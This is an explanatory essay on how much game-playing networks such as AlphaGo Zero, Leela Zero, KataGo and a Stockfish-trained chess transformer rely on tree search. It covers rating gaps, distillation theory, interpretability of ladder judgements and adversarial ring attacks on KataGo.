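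Model fitting can only identify the best of the models being compared. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) compared more than 30 standard models, including model-free, model-based and Bayesian ones, with very small networks fitted to the choices of individual animals. Networks of one to four units predicted the choices better than any of the standard models. For rats in the two-stage task, a two-unit network did about as well as the best network. Neither the planner nor the known habits fully described those animals' behavior.

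## AlphaZero with its search switched off

If a full program and its raw network play the same opponents, the difference between their ratings measures how much of the program's strength depends on searching when it chooses a move. The best-known figures come from AlphaGo Zero.

### The gap in AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues used a larger version of AlphaGo Zero in their final tournament than in the three-day run. It trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, and its network has 79 adjustable layers plus 2 in the policy output. The full program had 5 seconds per move, about twelve times as long as a search took in the three-day run. The raw network played the move it gave the highest probability. The main opponents were other versions of AlphaGo, all of which search.

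| Player | Hardware | Elo rating | Raw network's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full | 4 tensor processors | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 tensor processors | 4,858 | 0.003% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 tensor processors | 3,739 | 1.9% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | one forward pass per move | 3,055 | |

The last column uses the usual Elo formula, in which a player rated *d* points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). The raw network is rated 2,130 points below the full program, so its expected score is about one point per 211,000 games.

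No tournament is long enough to measure such a score directly, so the ratings connect the two versions through the players in between. The formula assumes that advantages add up along this chain, which can fail if one program has a weakness that only some opponents exploit. Games among closely related programs also tend to inflate ratings. To counter this, Silver and colleagues fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs at previously published ratings, and included AlphaGo Fan's match against the professional Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match against the professional Lee Sedol. Near the top of the scale, the formula agrees well with a separate result. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87%, and it won 89 of 100 games when each side had two hours.

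The figure of one in 211,000 is therefore only a rough extrapolation, but the full program is clearly much stronger than the raw network. The raw network is still a very good player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 processors.

Switching off the search also removes the value output from the choice of move, because the raw network chooses by move probabilities alone. The 2,130 points therefore measure the combined contribution of the search and the value output. A player that tried each legal move once and picked the one with the best value estimate would use more of what the network has learned, but it would need up to 361 extra forward passes.

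### A network that matched its planner

The gap can also be close to zero, depending on which planner the network is compared with. Anthony and colleagues showed this in Hex, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They call the loop of expert search and apprentice network Expert Iteration.

The first expert was plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. It judged positions by playing games out at random. The apprentice network trained on 100,000 of the expert's searches, then on three more batches of 100,000 from positions that arose in the apprentice's own play. The extra data raised its rating by 120 points. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the expert. With so few games, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 61%, so the two were about equally strong.

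One forward pass had matched 10,000 simulations, yet after the first batch of data the apprentice still chose a different move from the expert in almost half of the positions. It could probably play as well anyway because random playouts make the expert's answer to any one position noisy. A network fitted to hundreds of thousands of such answers can average out some of the noise and in places play better than the expert. This outcome isn't guaranteed. Anthony and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on Atari video games, in which a network trained on 800,000 MCTS moves remained well below its planner.

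MCTS guided by the apprentice network beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 Elo points. By comparison, plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version, a lead of about 42 points. Since the network alone was roughly level with plain MCTS, combining it with search added almost 600 points to its rating.

This pattern follows from the training loop, in which every improvement in the network also strengthens the search it is trained to match. Anthony and colleagues report that later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, so a raw network can outplay a full search that uses an older network. But search with the current network stays ahead of that network alone as long as searching still improves its play. A successful training loop should therefore produce a persistent gap between the two, whether or not the network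 has learned to search on its own.

The Hex results also show why a rating can't be translated into an amount of internal search. The same computation in the same layers matches a different number of simulations depending on which search it is compared with. The raw Hex network played about as well as plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations, but only about as well as MCTS guided by the same network with one simulation, because a guided search that stops at the root has only the network's own probabilities to use.

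### What one round of distillation copies

The selection rule in AlphaZero's search balances measured values against the network's probabilities. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) found that the resulting visit counts approximate the solution to an explicit optimization problem, which makes it possible to say how far a single search can move the network's training target.

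Let π be the network's prior probabilities for the moves at the root, **q** the values that the search has measured, and **y** any probability distribution over the moves. The visit distribution approximates the **y** that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π, y).

The sum is the expected value of choosing a move according to **y**. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)), which is zero when **y** equals the prior and grows when **y** gives little probability to moves that the prior favours. The weight of this penalty is

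λ = c√N / (|A| + N),

where *N* is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves, and *c* the constant from the selection rule. For large *N*, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The solution is

y(a) = λ · π(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α set to whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula above holds because, over a long search, each move's value plus bonus approaches a common level, α. Grill and colleagues add one visit per move to the counts, so a move's share of the visits is (1 + n)/(|A| + N). The bonus then equals λ · π(a) divided by that share. Setting q(a) plus the bonus equal to α and solving for the share gives the formula.

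We can check this on the three-move position from the account of the training loop. Its priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its measured values were 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30, and *c* was 1. After 100 simulations, λ is 10/103, or about 0.097. The probabilities then add up to 1 when α is about 0.39, which is also the level at which the three totals had settled. The solution gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.69 and 0.11, while the actual visit shares were 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The next table shows the solution for other numbers of simulations if the measured values stay the same.

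| Simulations | λ | A | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.258 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.295 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.333 |

Always playing B would give 0.35, so each row achieves part of the possible gain. The prior has a penalty of zero, so the solution's expected value can never be lower than the prior's, by the search's own estimates. The penalty also can't exceed the gain in expected value. In this example no distribution can gain more than 0.35 − 0.195 = 0.155, so after 100 simulations the divergence from the prior is at most 0.155/0.097, or about 1.6 nats. The actual divergence is about 0.4 nats.

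Each distillation step therefore trains the network towards a limited improvement on its own current answer. The improvement can be large when there are many simulations, as the last row shows, but it always starts from the prior. In practice, the visit counts are more conservative than the formula. Suppose the position had a fourth move with a prior of 0.001 that the search hadn't yet tried. Its value would start at zero, so its total after 100 simulations would be only 0.01, far below 0.39, and the search wouldn't try it even if it won the game. Grill and colleagues list this as a weakness of visit counts, along with the delay before a newly discovered good move accumulates visits. A version of the algorithm that computed the solution directly from the measured values outperformed the original, especially with few simulations.

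This result means that the network only needs to predict which of its preferences the search will correct and by how much, because the target for each move is the prior multiplied by λ/(α − q(a)). Over hundreds of thousands of updates, such corrections can add up to a strong policy even if the network never learns to carry out a search. That makes it more plausible that the network relies on heuristics, since each correction could be a small adjustment to existing rules. But it doesn't rule out internal search, because representing what happens after a move may be a good way to predict that the search will lower that move's probability.

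### Exchanging search for training

If a network can learn from the results of searches, more training should reduce the amount of search it needs during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The networks were small, with at most 8 layers of 1,024 units, but the best one, using a 64-node search, played about as well as a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

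To measure how computation in training trades off against computation during play, Jones tested snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Larger trees made the same snapshot stronger, up to a plateau. Comparing combinations of training and play computation that reached the same Elo rating, he found that a tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase during play. This held down to a tree with a single node, where the network plays with almost no search.

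Suppose a network needs a 64-node search to reach some rating. If its size stays fixed, the computation per move is roughly proportional to the number of nodes, so ten times the training should cut the requirement by a factor of 15, to about 4 nodes. Increasing training by a further factor of 3.4 should cut it to one, so replacing the whole search takes about 34 times the original training. Replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times as much.

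Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the original training used as much computation as searching for one million moves. Increasing it tenfold adds the equivalent of nine million searches, and each later move saves 14/15 of a search, so the extra training reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. Jones was surprised that the rate was so close to even, since he had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for the whole range of positions that might occur.

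Jones's result covers one simple game and small networks, so the same rate may not hold for Go. The range of skill is also smaller in his game, where about 2,000 Elo points separate random from perfect play on the 9×9 board. That is slightly less than the gap between AlphaGo Zero's raw network and the full program. His result still shows that a player with no search can have the same rating as one with a substantial search.

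### Where the strength comes from

Ratings for the raw network and the full program don't show how much policy, value and search each contribute to playing strength. *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) separated these contributions in AlphaZero agents that learned four-in-a-row, a game simple enough for detailed models of human players. During training, the agents' value estimates improved and their searches became deeper, as earlier modelling had found for people. Both changes made the agents stronger, but the quality of the policy contributed most.

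This finding fits the idea that training gives the network much of the benefit of search. The policy may still play worse without the planner, because AlphaZero also uses the policy to direct its search, and some of the program's strength comes from examining the moves the policy ranks highly.

Silver and colleagues found that a program can become stronger even when its policy predicts moves less accurately. They trained several network designs on the same two million games and combined each with the same search. Merging separate policy and value networks into one made the policy slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves, but it made the value estimates more accurate and the program about 600 Elo points stronger. They attribute the gain in strength partly to faster computation, but more to the shared layers, which have to support both the policy and the value estimates.

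How much search matters during play also depends on the task. Hamrick and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, modified MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of its environment. In most of the environments they tried, search helped mainly during training, by producing better policy targets and more informative data. Shallow, simple planning often did as well as more complex planning. At evaluation, search helped only slightly in unfamiliar situations, and only when the model was highly accurate.

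In such environments, a raw network would do nearly as well as one with search. A small gap between them therefore doesn't suggest that the raw network is searching internally, since the task may need hardly any search. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't fully test sophisticated reasoning. Go clearly demands more, given the gap of 2,130 points.

### When adding search makes an agent worse

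The comparisons so far assume that a planner improves on its network, or at least doesn't harm it. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear exception in simulated robot control. Their planner simulates many three-step sequences of actions, without building a tree, and adds a value estimate at the end of each. It carries out the first action of a good sequence and plans again.

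They used this planner with two learning programs of similar design. TD-MPC2 was built to plan with its learned model, while MR.Q learns a model only to improve its internal representations and normally chooses actions with its policy network. Across 17 tasks, planning improved TD-MPC2 in 12 but made MR.Q worse in 16. Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, with a maximum score of 1,000, MR.Q's predictions of the value of a planned sequence were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

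Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated. For example, if five actions are each worth 10 and the value network estimates them at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the planner picks the one estimated at 12, which is worth only 10.

Training corrects such errors poorly here because the program updates its value estimates as if the policy network will choose the next action, but the planner chose the actions in the data. The update therefore relies on estimates for actions that seldom occur in the data, so inflated values can persist. Using the planner's choices in the update would avoid the mismatch, but it would require a computationally intensive search for every training sample.

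Their remedy is to train ten value networks and always use the lowest estimate, in both training and planning. On one set of tasks, MR.Q's normalised score was 1.46 without planning, 0.67 with only the planner added, and 1.54 with the planner and the ten value networks. But on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, the corrected version scored 0.81, still slightly below MR.Q's 0.84 without planning.

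Chang and colleagues also describe a case where planning can fail even with a perfect model and perfect values. An agent must choose the one correct action out of ten at every step of a chain, and a single mistake means failure. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the correct one at length 3, but only about one chance in ten million at length 10. Following the value estimates one step at a time would solve the problem immediately. AlphaZero's search is less prone to this failure because its priors direct it to promising moves.

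AlphaZero should also be less affected by the mismatch in training. Its value network learns from the results of games that the planner played, so the values describe play with search. The experiments on robot control are not evidence that search harms a chess or Go program. But they do suggest that when a raw network performs as well as the full system, or better, the reason may be a badly matched planner, so the performance alone does not show that the network searches internally.

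### What extra thinking time can reveal

The rating gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without its search rules out the possibility that the raw network reproduces the whole of the 5-second search. If it did, the two would choose the same moves and have the same rating. The gap does not show how the network produces its weaker but still strong play. The network could be using a large collection of heuristics, or an internal search that covers only a few moves or stops after a few steps. Either would leave mistakes for the explicit search to correct.

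One way to tell the two apart is to keep the weights fixed, double the time per move several times, and measure playing strength. A planner should get stronger. The Hex program MoHex, for instance, scored about 25% against Anthony and colleagues' final player when MoHex ran 10,000 simulations per move and about 41% when it ran 100,000, a gain of almost 130 Elo points. A feed-forward policy network makes only one pass, so it returns the same probabilities however much time it has.

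The players have to be well below perfect play, because a planner that already plays perfectly gains nothing from extra time either. The experimenter also has to keep any program running the network from using the extra time in other ways. For example, a Go position can be rotated and reflected to give eight equivalent boards, and averaging the network's answers to all eight might cancel some errors. The program would then play slightly better by using eight times the computation, although no pass through the network could build on the results of another.

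With these precautions, the test identifies programs that can extend their computation at decision time. A feed-forward network that gains nothing from extra time may still carry out a search of fixed length. For example, the network of maxima for the five-level decision tree compares every branch, but extra time would not help it because each of its layers runs once. The test is more informative for recurrent networks, some of which improve when given extra steps before acting.

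For a feed-forward network, the experimenter has to vary the difficulty of the problem instead of the time, and look for a point beyond which the network fails. A fair measure of difficulty has to come from outside the program, for example from the length of a forced sequence on the board. Counting the simulations that AlphaZero's planner needs before it settles on its final move would be circular, because the planner starts from the network's own probabilities and settles sooner when the network already prefers the right move. The raw network would therefore do worse on the "harder" positions even if it used nothing but heuristics.

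## Ladders in Go: long forced sequences in a network of fixed depth

A ladder is a forced chase across a Go board. Its outcome can depend on a single stone far from where it starts. A search can easily find the outcome by following the chase, but a policy network has to predict it in one forward pass.

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and the stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. In the diagram, o is the defender's stone, # marks the attacker's stones, and the numbers give the next eight moves, with the defender playing the odd ones.

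```
. . . 8 . .
. . 4 7 . .
. # 3 5 6 .
# o 1 2 . .
. # # . . .
```

The defender's stone has one liberty left. On move 1 the defender extends the group, giving it two liberties, and on move 2 the attacker fills one of them. This exchange repeats, and the chase advances one point diagonally every four moves. If it reaches the edge of the board, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. If one of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes, and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones.

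In a ladder, each side has only one sensible move at every step. A search that follows only these moves therefore needs about one simulation per move, or about 60 for a ladder that crosses the board.

### Dependent steps and shortcuts

A layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so an 80-layer network can carry out at most 80 steps that each depend on the one before. The largest version of Leela Zero, the open-source Go program that Leela Chess Zero is based on, has 80 layers, in 40 blocks of two. To play out a ladder internally, the network would have to place a stone, find the remaining liberty, place the next stone, and so on. Even at two layers per move, a 60-move ladder would take 120 layers.

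The answer doesn't require that many steps, however, because a ladder always has the same shape. Its path is known in advance, and the outcome usually depends on whether the first stone in that path belongs to the defender or the attacker. Some human players judge ladders this way, by looking along a band six points wide instead of imagining the moves. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, one participant describes how a network could do the same. Some layers would pass along the colour of the closest stone on each diagonal, and later layers would compare neighbouring diagonals. The participant thought this was probably close to the most complicated rule gradient descent could find.

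The shortcut takes far fewer layers. Leela Zero's layers are convolutional, so each computes new numbers for a point from the 3×3 area around it. Information can travel one point per layer, or two per block. A stone 18 points away, on the opposite edge, can affect the evaluation of a move after nine blocks, even though a ladder across that distance would take dozens of moves.

### A game with no known shortcut

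People disagree about whether such shortcuts exist for most tasks. In a discussion of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, one participant argued that heuristics are enough for any level of performance. In this participant's view, a network with enough capacity and training could play chess well using a very large number of heuristics, and in the limit it could store the best move for every position.

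Another participant replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end, and the SHA-256 hash of the result replaces the string. The hash function scrambles its input, so similar inputs give unrelated outputs. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1.

If the game starts from the empty string, a player can face only 1,023 positions, so a lookup table would be enough. A random starting string rules out the table. A player must then work out up to 1,024 possible endings, and nothing in the current string indicates which are good. A network could compute the endings in parallel, but it couldn't shorten the computation of any one. SHA-256 has 64 rounds, each of which uses the output of the previous one, so ten turns take at least 640 rounds in sequence.

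The participant who had defended heuristics answered that the claim applied to realistic tasks, but could not define them. The same participant later became unsure whether a network would fail even at a one-player version with random starting strings, since it might reach some accuracy without memorizing the answers.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already does some search, and that it would have to do more to match the full program. The defender of heuristics expected that a larger network trained in the same way would no longer do anything like a tree search. Experiments on networks of different sizes could help settle their disagreement about what happens as networks grow.

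Ladders are an intermediate case between chess played entirely from stored rules and the hash game. Reading a ladder move by move requires a long chain of dependent steps, but its regular shape usually allows a shortcut. When several stones are near the path, the shortcut becomes unreliable and a player may have to work through the moves.

### What carries the ladder judgement in Leela Zero

In *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, Haoxing Du (2023) looked for signs of internal search in Leela Zero's 40-block network. Like AlphaGo Zero's, the network was trained on searches of up to 1,600 simulations per move. Its input contains the stones from the last eight turns and whose turn it is, but no separate information about ladders. Du studied only the raw network, without tree search.

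The test used 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contained the start of the same ladder, with the attacker to move, and one also had a ladder breaker. The positions of the ladder and the breaker varied between pairs. The move that continues the ladder had a mean log-probability of −0.925 (corresponding to a probability of 39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one, so the network takes the distant stone into account.

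To find out where, Du patched activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it, and measured how much of the 2.45-point gap in log-probability this closed. Each block computes 256 numbers for every point on the board, and a *channel* is one of these numbers across all 361 points. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five blocks closed 79.9% of the gap, while the next most important channel closed 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaces 1,805 of the 462,080 numbers in those blocks and lowers the typical probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%.

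By the fifth block, the activations in channel 118 differ sharply between the two boards. In Du's example, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, so the network evaluates the ladder almost as early as it can. Four blocks span seven or eight points, a distance that a ladder takes about 30 moves to cover. The first five blocks contain only ten layers, too few to play out the chase move by move.

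Channel 118 seems to detect a stone in a certain direction rather than a ladder, and other parts of the network apparently determine whether that stone matters. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder remained, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. One would expect this of a shortcut that checks the diagonal.

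Du also found channels whose activations looked like a ladder being played out across the board. Patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the judgement. Without that check, they could easily have passed for evidence of internal simulation. Du concluded that the network reads ladders using simple heuristics rather than internal search.

The evidence supports this for simple ladders. Du studied only one of the four diagonal directions in detail, but colleagues found similar channels for the others. The ladders also had only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. Du thinks it did badly on longer ladders because they were rare in training, since players almost never play ladders out. The poor results on longer ladders are also evidence against simulation, because a ladder that is already well under way leaves fewer moves to simulate.

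How the network computes channel 118 remains largely unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of channel and block that help to form it, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the original gap. The comparison of diagonals is a plausible description of the shortcut, but nobody has traced it in the weights.

### Ladder blindness

Earlier versions of Leela Zero often misjudged ladders, a weakness Go programmers call ladder blindness. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Go player xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on a position in which White can start a ladder. In a second version of the position, xela changed the stones in the other three corners so that the ladder fails. The table gives the probability each raw network assigned to starting the ladder and the program's choice after a search of 2,000 simulations.

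| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder fails | Choice after search when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | another move |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | another move |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | another move |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | the ladder |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | the ladder |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | the ladder |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | another move |

Only the 40-block network distinguished the two versions in a forward pass. The nearest ladder breaker was 12 points from the ladder move, a distance six blocks can cover, so the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had enough layers for the information to arrive but had not learned to use it. The networks also had different amounts of training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra blocks.

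The searches with networks 116, 157 and 173 did not correct the mistake. Network 116 assigned only 6% to the defender's attempt to escape, so the search spent just 34 simulations on it. Those simulations followed the ladder only as far as a position that the network evaluated as 79% in White's favour. Network 57 was less one-sided, and its search read the ladder to the end and rejected it after about 500 simulations. In xela's view, search can overcome a blind spot in the policy, but only with a massive number of simulations. In the same thread, another player ran a later 40-block network for 1.3 million simulations on a related position, and only three of them tested the escape that mattered.

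Tree search also has to solve the same ladder repeatedly because it treats every variation separately. It may solve the ladder in one variation but misjudge it in the next. A human player reads a ladder once and rereads it only if a new stone could affect the result.

David Wu, the developer of the Go program KataGo, avoided the problem by using a conventional routine to work out which stones a ladder would capture and including the result in the network's input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this solved the issue for KataGo. The original AlphaGo had similar inputs, but DeepMind left them out of AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach the top level without hand-made features.

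A program that receives a ladder's result as input searches the chase less when the ladder fails. This is a drawback in the rare positions where the chase is still correct because the forced moves help the attacker on the far side of the board. The input also makes KataGo unsuitable for Du's question, since its skill with ladders comes partly from a routine outside the network.

### Rings that KataGo misjudges

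Wu could add a ladder routine because Go programmers already knew about ladder blindness. Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness by training an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate usually drops sharply just before the capture, often by only one move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games.

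Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that information about a group passes from stone to stone as it moves through the layers. In a group that forms a ring, the information would return to where it started. Without detecting the repetition, the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. A commenter under Du's study suggests that the network makes the same error with *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that protect a group. Two eyes make a group permanently safe, so counting one eye twice would make the network wrongly certain that the group is safe.

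Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by one stone, which completes or breaks a ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, and later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This is some evidence of where in the network the error appears, but it doesn't confirm the counting hypothesis.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, about 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training started from positions with such rings. The resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues did the same with later KataGo networks and tried two more defences.

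One defence alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a layer can combine information from any two points on the board. The table shows how often an adversary trained or adapted for each network won. The figures for the December 2023 network come from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

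| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
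| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for one and ten million simulations come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The result for 100,000 simulations comes from only 40 games. The table shows that every defence left the network open to a new version of the attack, but it doesn't rank the defences, because different rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training.

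The vision transformer result counts against one version of Wu's hypothesis, that the error comes from convolutional layers passing information only between neighbouring points. If that were so, a network without the restriction should have avoided the error. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem. They suspect self-play instead. These rings seldom arise when a program plays only against itself, so training does little to correct a rule that works for ordinary groups.

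Researchers found a defence against each fixed attack with relatively little computation. But the defence doesn't carry over to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although human players find all of them about equally easy to handle. One would expect a collection of heuristics to fail in this way.

### Why search corrects these errors slowly

KataGo's planner, like AlphaZero's, relies on its network for both priors and evaluations. If the network misjudges a ring, it repeats the mistake at almost every position in the search tree. The search gets a correct result only from simulations that reach the capture, or get close enough for the network to evaluate the position correctly.

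The selection rule makes such simulations rare. If every move leads to the same mistaken evaluation, the measured values are equal, and the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. Suppose the capture takes three attacking moves, and KataGo makes the expected replies in between. If the network assigns each attacking move a probability of 1%, about one simulation in a million reaches the capture. At 0.1% each, about one in a billion does. Backup then averages that result with all the mistaken ones. Once a simulation has found the capture, the search visits that branch more often and the correction speeds up, but finding the capture may take a very long time.

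Real searches can be as slow as this example suggests. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five games with positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after one billion simulations. More search makes the paper's attack less successful, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues shows that even a small search can help when the consequences are only a few moves away. Their adversary got KataGo's raw network to pass while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against the raw network. Even a version that accurately modelled KataGo's search won only 88% of games when KataGo used 8 simulations, and 8% when it used 16. A search needs to look only two passes ahead to reach the end of the game, where it can use the exact result under the rules instead of the network's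 estimate.

The ring attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether KataGo's network searches internally. KataGo still loses most of its games to this attack when it searches with ten million simulations, so a raw network that misses the capture doesn't necessarily lack an internal search. An internal search that relied on the same faulty evaluation could fail in the same way. A more informative test would use positions that the network misjudges at the start of a forced sequence but evaluates correctly near its end, because even a short internal search should improve the choice of move there.

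## A chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Leela Zero and KataGo learn from searches that their own networks guide, so the network and the planner can share a mistake. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a separate planner, Stockfish 16, which was the strongest chess engine at the time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations and tested how well the networks play without a tree search. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips branches that can no longer affect the choice of move, and evaluates the positions it reaches with a small neural network.

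### Three prediction targets

The training positions come from 10 million games played on Lichess, a free online chess server. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position and another 50 evaluating each legal move in it. The largest training set contains 15.3 billion of these move evaluations, or *action-values*, which would take 8,864 days to compute one after another.

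Stockfish's scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted them to win percentages with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)),

so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59% and a ten-pawn advantage 97.5%. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin.

In the action-value version, the network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the move's value. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest expected value. In the *state-value* version, the network receives only a position. The program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. In *behavioural cloning*, the network learns only which move Stockfish rated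 highest. It outputs a probability for every possible move in one forward pass, as AlphaZero's policy network does.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the three using networks of 9 million parameters each. For the puzzle scores and the first column of ratings, the networks trained on positions from the same million games. For the last column, each network trained on 40 million examples.

| Target | Forward passes per move | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
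|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | one per legal move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| State-values | one per legal move | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move | one | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network outperforms the state-value network because it has more data, since each position supplies about 30 action-values but only one state-value. The lead disappears when the networks train on equal numbers of examples, but behavioural cloning is still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because behavioural cloning's target doesn't record how good the other moves were. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues also found that networks trained only on the chosen move were weaker.

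The number of forward passes may matter too. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero was 215 points stronger when it used its value output to rate every legal move than when it played its policy output's first choice. For Leela Chess Zero, the gap was 126 points. The two outputs are trained on different targets, so these gaps don't isolate the benefit of comparing moves, but they suggest it is substantial.

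### Playing strength

The main experiments used action-values and the full training set. The table compares the resulting networks with other programs in the same tournament. The puzzles are 10,000 Lichess problems, and a player solves one only by finding every move of the solution.

| Player | Tree search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2,025 | 88.9% |
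| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 MCTS simulations | yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | no | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 MCTS simulations | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
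| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Larger networks played better, although most of the gain came between 9 and 136 million parameters. Size helped only with enough training data. When the data came from just 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit.

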